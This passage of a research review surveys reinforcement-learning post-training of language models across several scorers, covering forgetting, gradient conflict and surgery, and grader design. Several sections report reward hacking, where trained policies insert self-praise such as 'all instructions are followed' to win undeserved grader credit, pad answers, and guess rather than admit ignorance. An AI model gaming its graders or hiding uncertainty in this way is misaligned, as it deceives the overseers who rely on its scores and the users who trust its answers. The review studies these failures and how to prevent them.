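| Training | Qwen maths | Qwen chat | Qwen overall | Llama maths | Llama chat | Llama overall |
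|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 61.3 | 3.3 | — | — | — | — |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | 42.4 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 18.9 |
| Maths, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 39.7 | 32.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| Chat, then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 | 21.5 |
| Mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| Mixed, whole-model surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Mixed, modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |

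The overall figure is the average of eleven benchmarks, which also cover instruction following, general knowledge and logic. Language models judge all three chat benchmarks. One uses a scale from −100 to 100, so a chat average can be negative.

Sequential training caused *forgetting*, the loss of a skill from an earlier stage. Training on maths after chat lowered Qwen's chat average from 47.9 to 41.0, while the reverse order lowered its maths average by only 1.3 points. Llama's chat average fell much further, from 29.2 after chat training to −0.1 after the maths training that followed.

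The team also describes *rigidity*, where training in an earlier stage limits what the model can learn in a later one. Qwen scored 38.3 on chat when it trained on maths first, 9.6 points below the model trained on chat alone. When it trained on chat first, its maths score was 0.9 points below that of the maths-only model.

The team attributes this to entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Maths training usually lowered entropy and chat training raised it. GRPO learns from differences between rollouts, so a policy that writes nearly the same reply eight times gives the preference model little to compare. The team therefore recommends training first on domains that keep entropy high. Qwen's overall averages fit this advice, but Llama scored higher with maths first (27.9 against 21.5).

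Some of the apparent forgetting may be due to format. After training on maths, then chat, then instruction following, Qwen averaged only 0.9 on maths but still averaged 35.3 across general knowledge and logic. It seems more likely that the model stopped giving answers in a form the checker accepts than that it forgot nearly all its maths. In an earlier test, maths scores also collapsed during a later chat stage when the maths reward had ignored format. They held up when the reward required the reasoning and response to appear in marked sections in the right order.

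When trained on both domains, Qwen scored 2.4 points lower on maths than the maths-only model and 9.9 points lower on chat than the chat-only model. The team then varied the ratio of maths to chat prompts from 1:9 to 9:1. Maths scores rose steadily with the share of maths prompts, but even at 9:1 the model scored below the maths-only one. Chat scores did not follow a simple pattern.

The loss in chat was concentrated in AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. Qwen's win rate there fell from 57.2% to 26.2%, while its WildBench score rose from 44.7 to 47.1 and its creative writing score barely changed. When the team added instruction following as a third domain, ordinary mixing gave Qwen a chat average of 49.3, above that of the chat-only model. Perhaps the third scorer offset the loss, but it would take repeated runs to distinguish this effect from chance.

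### Removing the conflicting part of an update

To look for the cause, the team computed separate gradients for maths and chat during mixed training and measured the angle between them. Cosine similarity is

$$\cos(g_m, g_c) = \frac{g_m \cdot g_c}{\|g_m\|\,\|g_c\|}$$

where $g_m$ is the change to the weights that the maths rollouts call for and $g_c$ the change that the chat rollouts call for. A value of 1 means that both point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 that they are opposed. Negative values occurred frequently.

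*Gradient surgery*, a technique from older work on multi-task learning, removes the opposing part. If $g_m \cdot g_c$ is negative, it replaces the maths gradient with

$$g_m' = g_m - \frac{g_m \cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\, g_c$$

and treats the chat gradient in the same way, using the original maths gradient. It then adds the two results.

A model with two weights might have a maths gradient of (1, 0) and a chat gradient of (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), which is at right angles to the maths gradient, so maths makes no immediate progress. Because the dot product $g_m \cdot g_c$ is negative (−1), gradient surgery changes the maths gradient to (0.5, 0.5) and the chat gradient to (0, 1). The new sum, (0.5, 1.5), has a positive dot product with both original gradients, so a small enough step helps both domains.

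Modular Gradient Surgery applies this test separately to each module, such as the attention block of one layer. Suppose the dot product of the two gradients is −2 in one module and +3 in another. The total is +1, so whole-model surgery would change nothing, while the modular version would change the gradients in the first module only. If the products were −3 and +2, whole-model surgery would change the gradients in both modules, including the one without a conflict. The projections took about 163 seconds of a 30-hour run, but the method must keep a separate gradient for each domain in memory.

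Surgery raised the overall average from 40.4 to 44.9 on Qwen and from 25.9 to 30.2 on Llama, in runs that mixed only maths and chat. AlpacaEval accounts for 3.0 of the 4.5 points gained on Qwen. Applying surgery module by module, rather than to the whole model at once, added only 0.7 points on Qwen and 0.1 on Llama.

When the mixture included instruction following, ordinary mixing scored 44.6 on Qwen and modular surgery scored 45.0. On Llama, they scored 27.3 and 32.6. These results are fairly good evidence that conflicting gradients do real damage on Llama, but weak evidence on Qwen.

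### Choosing the order by measured damage

In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each domain in a separate stage and ordered the stages based on measurements. Verifiers scored maths, code and question answering. For creative writing, a language model compared pairs of answers and returned a win, a tie or a loss.

Their measure is *backward transfer*, the effect of training on task $j$ on accuracy at task $i$:

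$$B_{ij} = \log \text{Acc}_i(\text{after training on } j) - \log \text{Acc}_i(\text{before})$$

For example, training on question answering alone lowered the writing score from 74.2 to 63.0, which gives log(63.0 / 74.2) = −0.16. Training on writing alone slightly raised the scores on the other three tasks.

A stage can only damage skills that the policy already has, so the predicted gain from an order is the sum of $B_{ij}$ over every pair in which $j$ comes after $i$. The best of the 24 possible orders for the four tasks was code, maths, question answering, then writing. Writing belongs at the end because training on it there harms no other task and can repair the damage that question answering did to writing. The prediction assumes that transfer stays constant throughout training and that each task reaches the same level regardless of its position.

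| Task | Before training | That task alone | All tasks mixed | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.5 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 60.4 |
| Question answering | 41.5 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| Code | 29.6 | 36.1 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Writing | 74.2 | 78.3 | 83.0 | 84.2 |

All three verified tasks did worse in the mixture than when trained alone, and maths ended below its starting point. Writing, the only task scored by a judge, did better in the mixture than alone. This is the opposite of the Qwen result with the Skywork preference model, where chat lost the most. The best training order beat mixing on maths, but more than half of that advantage comes from one small competition set, AMC23, where the best order scored 70.0 and mixing scored 51.0.

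Li and colleagues also found that maths and code training lowered entropy on every task, while writing training raised it. To test whether this mattered, they changed the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the rollouts are. To imitate the low entropy that earlier verifier stages leave, they trained on writing at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1.0, which raised the writing score from 78.3 to 82.5. Training on question answering at 1.2 instead of 1.0 cut its accuracy from 51.4% to 13.9%.

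Two teams observed the same changes in entropy but drew opposite conclusions about order. One would put chat before maths so that the policy keeps exploring, and the other would put writing last so that the verified tasks train at low entropy. Their starting models, scorers and tasks all differed, and any of these could matter. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* reports a run that trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking in the order Li and colleagues recommend. The model's maths score fell from 66.49 after the maths stage to 57.66 at the end, so an order that works for one model evidently can't be assumed to work for another.

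### Unequal influence on the shared weights

GRPO cancels the scale of each scorer in a routed run, but gradients can still differ greatly in size between domains. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) at Meta found such differences even when all the scorers were verifiers. They sampled each task equally often and measured the squared length of its gradient. It was up to 15 times as large for code as for MATH, a set of competition problems. For simple arithmetic it was up to 33 times as large as for harder maths tasks, which makes the gradient itself up to about 5.7 times as long.

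Wu and colleagues found that code had among the lowest gains in average reward despite having the largest gradients, and that arithmetic gained little after the early part of training. They used these gains to measure learning, comparing average reward in a window of steps before a given point with that in a window after it. The finding matters because large gradients would be harmless, or even useful, if they marked the tasks with the most to learn.

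They also tried sampling tasks with larger gradients more often, with a minimum share of 10% for each task. Across three models and two sets of tasks, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. The largest drop was from 69.67% to 66.00%, and the one rise was from 63.33% to 64.20%.

Advantage size, rewards and answer lengths do not explain the imbalance. Within a task, larger advantages went with larger gradients, but advantages of the same size produced gradients of very different sizes on different tasks. A developer therefore cannot infer a scorer's influence in a routed run from its share of the prompts or from its advantages.

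Groups in which every rollout gets the same score distort the shares further. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* that such groups are much more common in some tasks than in others. Discarding these groups and sampling replacements fills the batch with tasks that rarely produce them. Their method restores the intended proportions after this filtering and gives more weight to tasks that score badly or have stopped improving. It raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points over ordinary GRPO.

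Ramesh and colleagues used only tasks with verifiable answers. The imbalance would probably be greater with a preference model, whose scores almost never tie. If 60% of the maths groups tie in a batch split evenly between maths and chat, chat supplies 71% of the groups that affect the weights.

### The case that reinforcement learning interferes less

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports more optimistic results from comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, on maths, science, logic and code. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained in one stage per domain, fine-tuning lowered its average accuracy by 23.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it by 24.9%. Accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 31% to 9% with fine-tuning and rose to 43% with reinforcement learning.

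The weight changes from reinforcement learning were also more than a hundred times smaller than those from fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the changes for different tasks was around 0.00001 with reinforcement learning and 0.1 or more with fine-tuning.

Zhu and colleagues trace this to the advantages, which sum to zero within a group. Let $S_k$ be the gradient that would make rollout $k$ more likely, and $\bar S$ the average of these over the group. Then

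$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k} A_k S_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k} A_k (S_k - \bar S)$$

Whatever all the rollouts have in common cancels, leaving only their differences. The paper uses this to derive a limit on the size of the dot product of two tasks' gradients, $|g_i \cdot g_j| \le V_i V_j$, where $V_i$ measures how much rollouts for the same prompt differ in task $i$. Those differences are small because the same policy writes all the rollouts.

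The limit is correct, but it restricts only the length of the gradients and not the angle between them, so two short gradients can still point in opposite directions. The same $V_i$ also limits how far the gradient from task $i$ can move the weights to improve that task, so learning and interference may shrink together without improving the ratio between them.

A stronger argument is that weight changes from separate training runs can be added together. Zhu and colleagues trained one model per task and summed the weight changes. The combined model kept about 95% of the single-task performance, compared with about 66% when they followed the same procedure with fine-tuned models.

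But every task in that test had a checkable answer. Two studies that also used other kinds of scorer had less success with merging. In the Modular Gradient Surgery study, averaging separately trained Qwen models gave a chat average of 6.9, against 47.9 for the chat-only model, while the maths average stayed at 59.6. When Li and colleagues merged their four single-task models, the writing score fell to 67.5, below its level before any training, although question answering and code kept most of their gains. The merging methods differed, so the comparison is loose, but in both studies the score fell most on the task without a verifier.

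### What cosine similarity misses

*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* gives a reason not to assume that two domains won't interfere just because the cosine between them is near zero. In a run that mixed four domains, the whole-model cosine between maths and question answering stayed close to zero. Yet in the sequential run, maths performance fell by 6.6 points during the question-answering stage and by a further 2.2 during the creative-writing stage.

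This evidence combines two different runs. The team measured the cosine in the mixed run, where maths ended only 2 points below the maths-only model. Most of the loss in the sequential run came from question answering, which uses the same kind of verifier as maths, so that loss did not require a preference model. Each result comes from a single run, although a Phi model showed a smaller loss of the same kind.

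The whole-model figure can be misleading. It adds up all the modules, so a conflict in one layer can cancel agreement in another, and the team found both between maths and question answering. It is also close to zero by default, because gradients from small batches are very noisy, and noisy directions in a space of billions of weights are nearly always almost orthogonal.

Cosine similarity also ignores gradient length. Suppose one task's gradient has length 5.7, another's has length 1, and the cosine between them is −0.2. The longer gradient contributes −1.14 along the shorter one's direction, and the shorter one contributes +1, so the combined update moves the shorter one's task backwards. If the gradients had equal lengths, that task would keep 80% of the progress its own gradient would make alone.

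The last problem is that gradients describe only the slope at the current weights. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* splits the damage from later training into two terms:

$$\Delta L = g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \bar H\, \delta$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the rise in the maths loss, the quantity that maths training reduces, and $g$ is the slope of that loss when maths training ends. The later stage changes the weights by $\delta$, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the loss between the old and new weights. If maths training has converged, $g$ is close to zero and the curvature term can account for most of the rise. For a single weight that starts at a minimum of the loss, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 if the curvature is 1 and by 0.5 if it is 100. The starting slope is zero in both cases, so comparing gradients there could not distinguish them.

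The team's repairs suggest that the damage is confined to a small part of the network and easy to reverse. The team undid the later changes in about a tenth of the network, choosing parts that maths and question answering both use and where the later training had pushed hard in a conflicting direction. This recovered 57.4% of the maths accuracy lost to question answering. A short return to maths training after the final stage brought the score from 57.66 back to 66.04, with little change elsewhere.

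At the end of the maths stage, the loss curved 4 to 7 times as sharply in the chosen direction as in random ones, which fits the theory. But the curvature had turned negative by the end of the question-answering stage, and the team did not measure the average curvature along the whole path.

In the same study, the neurons that changed most for one domain overlapped little with those that changed most for another. But maths and question answering activated many of the same neurons when the model answered, so a change made for one could still affect the other. The near-orthogonal updates that Zhu and colleagues report therefore don't rule out training on one domain harming another.

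A negative cosine similarity does not establish lasting harm, because later training steps can make up for a bad one. Cosine similarity can help locate a conflict, particularly when measured module by module, but only comparing the finished models can show whether one scorer changed what the model learned from another.

### Capability is not honesty

The benchmarks in all six studies measure capability, covering maths, code, puzzles, knowledge, instruction following and the quality of writing or chat. None tests honesty or sycophancy. The closest is PopQA, a set of factual questions used in the Modular Gradient Surgery study, but it counts correct answers, so admitting ignorance scores no higher than a wrong guess.

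The chat results are especially hard to interpret because language models judge the answers, and a judge may reward confidence or agreement as well as usefulness. When surgery raises Qwen's chat average from 38.0 to 50.6, the model may have become more helpful, more ingratiating, or both. Li and colleagues also recommend putting the judge's stage last, which leaves no later verifier stage to correct any bad habits the model learns from the judge.

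The models in these experiments would be well suited to the missing test of whether mixing scorers interferes with honesty. Researchers could give the maths-only, chat-only and mixed versions the same problems, tell each version that a correct answer is wrong, and count how often it abandons that answer. They could also ask each version whether it had solved a problem that it had failed. If the mixed version did worse than both others, that would be evidence of interference.

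## Experiments that put several scorers on the same answer

With routed rewards, the scorers affect each other only through their updates to the shared weights. When several scorers grade the same answer, one can also correct another directly, because an answer that exploits the first may get a low score from the second. This only works if the two make different mistakes. For example, if a language model grader rewards self-praise, a second language model may well do the same, but a program that counts words gives no credit for it.

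### Rubric, holistic and code scores in one reward

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, by researchers at Fudan University and China Telecom, gives each answer up to three scores. Before training, GPT-5 writes a rubric for every prompt, and a smaller model turns explicit requirements, such as a word limit, into short programs. During training, a language model marks each criterion as met, partly met or unmet (1, 0.5 or 0), and the weighted average is the rubric score $s_r$. The same model also rates the answer as a whole from 0 to 10, without the rubric, and a tenth of that rating is the holistic score $s_g$. The code score $s_c$ is the share of the programs that the answer passes. The reward is

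$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha} & \text{if } n > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{s_r + \alpha s_g}{1 + \alpha} & \text{if } n = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the number of programs for the prompt and $\alpha$ is the weight of the holistic score.

Suppose an impressive answer has a rubric score of 0.8 and a holistic score of 0.9 but passes only one of two programs. With $\alpha = 1$, its reward is 0.73. A plainer answer with the same rubric score, a holistic score of 0.6 and two passes gets 0.80. The team lowered $\alpha$ steadily during training because it believed overall impressions help most early on. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the rewards approach 0.65 and 0.90. The team also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so a small weight stays small, but a scorer's effective weight still depends on how much its scores vary.

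To find out what each part of the reward contributed, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model several times with the same prompts, settings and budget, changing only the reward. IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and WritingBench tests writing.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
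| Skywork preference model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and holistic | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, holistic and code | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

Most of the rise from 40.3 to 47.8 came from the rubric, which reached 47.2 on its own. The holistic score added only 0.6 to the average, and its effects on the three tests are about the size of the variation between runs. Code checks added another 2.1 points, mainly through a 3.5-point gain on IFEval. We would expect them to help there, since IFEval tests the kind of requirement that they check.

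The holistic score looked much more useful when the team tested the scorers on finished answers. On RewardBench v2, which measures how well a scorer ranks responses, the rubric alone scored 77.0, the holistic rating alone 80.0, and the two together 84.7. Adding code raised the score to 85.1. The holistic score's declining weight may partly explain why it helped less in training. A scorer can evidently improve the ranking of fixed answers without improving a trained policy by much.

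The Skywork preference model alone raised WritingBench by 8.3 points, slightly more than the rubric and holistic scores together, but lowered IFEval by 1.0. The ablation has no run that pairs it with the code checks, even though they are strong where it is weak. The holistic score can't stand in for the preference model, because it comes from a prompted language model rather than a model trained on preferences. The study therefore shows that programs can add something to language-model judgements, but not what happens when a trained preference model and a verifier score the same answer.

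The team also acknowledges that the reward does not resolve severe disagreement between scorers. With $\alpha = 1$ and no programs, an answer with a rubric score of 0.2 and a holistic score of 0.9 gets 0.55, the same as an answer that scores 0.55 on both. The first answer may be fluent but miss most of what the user asked for, which can't be seen from the average.

### Answers that praise themselves to the grader

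A fluent but inadequate answer is especially likely to get credit if it describes itself as adequate. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, with a language model checking each answer against a rubric. Early in their experiments, the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", and the grader gave these answers undeserved high scores.

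He et al. responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. One required the response to be free of artefacts such as verbose self-evaluation, and the other required it to be complete, with its last sentence not cut off. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, and that the artefacts and overlong answers appeared when they left the criteria out. They give examples but no rates, so it is hard to say how common the behaviour was or whether a subtler version survived.

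Much of the new criteria's effect probably came from how He and colleagues calculated the reward. An answer got 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so detected self-praise reduced the reward to 0. If the reward were an average of ten equally weighted criteria, detected self-praise would lower the reward by only 0.1. The policy could make up that loss if the same praise earned undeserved credit on one other criterion. The strict reward also gave better results on their test of instruction following (58.1% against 53.6% when the reward was the fraction of criteria met).

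They also trained the grader on human judgements, which raised its F1 score, a measure of agreement that penalises both false credits and missed ones, from 0.515 to 0.728. They found the trained grader harder to exploit.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the same behaviour in a run that added a verifier. The policy learns to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. A language model rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the average is multiplied by five to give a rubric score between 5 and 25. For some of the data, a rule-based program also checks the prediction and gives 0 or 25. The team weighted the rubric score and the rule-based score 9 to 1, and calls the rule-based score an "objective anchor" against reward hacking.

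If the ratio is a weighting of the two scores, a passed check adds 2.5 points to the reward, and raising one of the five ratings by a point adds 0.9. Self-praise that raised three ratings by a point each would therefore outweigh a failed check. The anchor also has no effect on prompts without a checking program, or in groups where the predictions all pass or all fail.

The policy learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the grader's instructions. The Qwen team used three defences against this. One was the verifier, which supplied a tenth of the reward. The other two limited what could influence the grader. It had to judge predictable content by exact match, so praise in such a passage earned nothing, and a parser removed the policy's reasoning before the grader saw the prediction.

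### Correct grading of an incomplete rubric

Self-praise misleads the grader about whether an answer meets the rubric. A policy can also satisfy the rubric while its answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated these two failures by training with one grader and evaluating with others.

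The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. They compared both graders with a stronger panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose verdicts did not affect the reward. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%.

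Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

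Better grading did not solve the second problem. For the medical run with the strong grader, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. With the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

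The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for containing certain things. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for the presence of a fact, a disclaimer or some formatting. Only 8.6% was for verified correctness or the absence of something undesirable. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. A rubric that penalised hedging would presumably make this worse, because the policy would lose its easiest way to mark a claim as doubtful.

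These findings are correlations from one training run per setting. The panel of language models is also not a neutral judge of quality, and it may be biased against long answers. But the same panel gave opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, so a difference in ability between judges cannot explain the reversal.

This suggests that a second grader with the same rubric, however accurate, would do little to catch faults the rubric omits. A holistic judge without the rubric, like the one in the prompt-level reward, seems a better complement because it can penalise those faults. Mahmoud and colleagues used such judges only for evaluation, so they did not test whether the policy would also have learned to exploit them if they had been used in training.

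### Random and systematic errors

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026) is more reassuring. The study trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using up to 12 rubric graders, which it calls "verifiers". Three expensive models then scored the trained models. The 8-billion-parameter models trained with a cheap grader, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average one percentage point below those trained with the best grader in each comparison, although Gemma disagreed with the expensive models on about a fifth of the medical criteria. Grading with Gemma cost 98.8% less than grading with the expensive models.

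The study also cites an earlier experiment in which researchers deliberately corrupted coding test results. With up to 20% of them flipped at random, the policy stayed within about a point of one trained on correct results.

A simple model shows why random errors do so little harm. Let $c$ be 1 if an answer really meets a criterion and 0 if it does not. The grader wrongly gives credit with probability $a$ and wrongly withholds it with probability $b$, regardless of anything else in the answer. The expected score is then

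$$E[r] = a + (1 - a - b)\,c$$

With both error rates at 20%, a good answer scores 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.2. If half the rollouts in a large group are good, GRPO gives a good one an average advantage of 0.6, compared with 1 under a perfect grader. The policy still improves, but more slowly and less steadily. At error rates of 50%, the term in brackets is zero and the policy learns nothing useful.

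The Qwen team ran into a similar limit when they tried a reward in which a judge decided whether a predicted output could have come from a real environment. Training barely converged. When a prediction was almost identical to the real output, the judge had no basis for choosing between them, so its verdict was mostly noise.

Systematic errors depend on some feature of the answer, and the policy can learn to produce that feature. Suppose a policy answers 30% of questions correctly, and 2% of its answers, right or wrong, contain a sentence of self-praise. The grader makes only one kind of mistake, which is to pass wrong answers that contain the sentence. Before training, it errs on 1.4% of answers, far less often than the random grader above. But an answer with the sentence always scores 1, and one without it scores 0.3 on average, so training makes the sentence more common. Once every answer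 contains it, the grader errs on 70% of them, and the policy has learned no new facts.

Two graders with similar agreement rates before training can have very different effects on the policies they train. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 score of 0.76 against the expensive models on difficult medical questions. Policies of 8 billion parameters started at 0.16 and ended at 0.34 when trained with Gemma 4 26B, but at 0.08 when trained with Qwen3 8B. The cause of the drop is unresolved, and the study did not test for exploitable biases, so we can't conclude that Qwen3 8B had a systematic fault.

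Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 false credits, and the errors do look systematic. They fall into three recurring types. The grader accepted part of a multi-part requirement (36.0%), treated something implied as stated (34.6%), or accepted a related but different point (29.4%). The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A second language model would therefore probably share many of the first one's faults.

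The rising share of false credits is weaker evidence than it seems, because even purely random errors would make up a larger share of new credits once the policy ran out of real improvements. The later decline on HealthBench is harder to explain by random errors.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In the Scale AI experiments, training with even the weak grader improved the medical model's HealthBench performance, so those runs also tolerated many grading errors, up to a point. The cheap-grader study compared final scores after about 100 steps on the medical questions and about 50 on the legal and financial ones, and does not claim that its results hold for longer training. Its expensive judges also used the same rubrics as the training rewards, so they could not have detected the kind of decline that appeared when the panel judged answers without the rubric. Its financial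 and legal answers grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and the study could not determine whether the added text was useful detail or padding.

Extra judges can be useful even if they never contribute to the reward. In the weak-grader runs, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had peaked, so a developer who watched only the reward would have had no reason to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how probable those answers were for the same policy without the rubric. This figure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score in all four main runs.

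### Two judges for one rubric

Averaging two graders' scores reduces random errors if those errors are independent, but it helps much less with a systematic fault. If only one grader has the fault, the policy still gets half of the undeserved reward, and if both have it, the policy gets all of it.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested averaging judges' ratings. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical and science questions, keeping the rubrics the same and varying only the judges. The HealthBench score ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 across single judges. Training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone gave 0.296, and training with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave 0.338. Averaging the two judges' ratings gave 0.307, worse than using DeepSeek-V3.1 alone.

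The remedy was to ignore answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. If two ratings differed by more than a set share of the scale (30% for this pair), the method replaced the answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. This made the answer's advantage zero, so it did not affect the update. For example, an answer rated 5 by one judge and 2 by the other averages 3.5 and would normally rank above an answer that both rate 3, but under this rule it has no effect. The rule removed about 5% of rollouts and raised the score to 0.347.

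Liu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the more confident judge. They reduced a judge's weight when the probabilities it assigned to the ratings from 1 to 5 were spread over several ratings. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, this alone gave 0.330, below the best single judge. Combined with dropping disputed answers, it gave the study's best result, 0.364. Weighting by confidence evidently could not replace dropping disputed answers, perhaps because a judge can be confidently wrong.

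These gains should be treated with some caution. GPT-4o-mini also scored HealthBench, so an ensemble that includes it has an advantage on that test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the best ensemble scored only slightly higher than the best single judge (0.412 versus 0.406, averaged over five training runs).

Dropping disputed answers also can't remove a bias that the judges share, and they appear to share one toward long answers. In a comparison on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the untrained model's answers averaged 1,610 characters. After training with any one of four judges, they averaged between 3,016 and 4,742. Two judges that both favour long answers will usually agree about them, so the filter keeps those answers.

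A length penalty worked better against this bias. Adding the penalty to the GPT-4o-mini reward cut the average answer length from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314. Part of that gain may be an artefact of the evaluation, which cut off answers at about 4,000 characters. Without the penalty, 43% of answers reached that limit.

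## Which scorers reward honesty and which punish it

An answer can be correct, complete and the right length but still hide the model's uncertainty. Whether a scorer rewards honesty depends on whether it scores an admission of ignorance above a confident guess, and a correction above agreement with a user's mistake. Most of the evidence comes from single-turn tasks and from runs with one scorer.

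### Why a right-or-wrong score pays for guessing

A verifier that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Suppose four rollouts for one question are a right guess, a wrong guess and two that say "I don't know". Under GRPO, the right guess gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three rollouts get −0.58. The two guesses average +0.58, so training makes guessing more likely and saying "I don't know" less likely.

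When the policy never answers a question correctly, every rollout scores 0 and the verifier provides no training signal. If the policy becomes less candid on such questions, the change must therefore carry over from questions where guesses sometimes succeed. This seems to happen. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites an experiment by Song and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning made models refuse unanswerable maths problems less often. Adding such problems to the training data, and rewarding refusal only on them, restored the refusals.

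Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted how many factual questions models left unanswered. They measured accuracy and calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right) only on questions that all the compared models attempted. These question sets differ between the three model families.

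| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5 | 0.598 |
| 14B, after imitating reasoning examples | 102 | 10.5 | 0.692 |
| 14B, after reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4 | 0.591 |
| 32B, after imitating reasoning examples | 76 | 17.5 | 0.640 |
| 32B, after reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1 | 0.600 |
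| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6 | 0.317 |

The table shows a very large fall in abstention, but it is weak evidence that verifiers caused it. In both Qwen families, almost all of the fall is already present after the imitation stage, before any reinforcement learning. The imitated examples came from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained partly with verifiers, so the Qwen models may have picked up its habit of answering instead of abstaining. DeepSeek-R1 answers more questions than DeepSeek-V3 and is also more accurate and better calibrated, and its training used preference models as well as rules. Song's experiment is better evidence that reinforcement learning itself can reduce refusals.

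The obvious fix is to penalize wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores $-\lambda$ and an abstention scores 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 3, for example, that threshold is 75%.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose sampled answers were right 70.1% of the time, which puts the break-even penalty at 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. With a quarter of that penalty, the trained models abstained on 1% and 3% of new problems. With four times the penalty, both models abstained on at least 99%, including every problem the model had solved in eight out of eight attempts before training. Abstaining on those problems is also dishonest, because the model claims not to know something it does know. With 1.25 times the break-even penalty,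 the model still answered 94% of problems, because its accuracy rose during training until answering again had a higher expected reward than abstaining.

### A bluff that no test can catch

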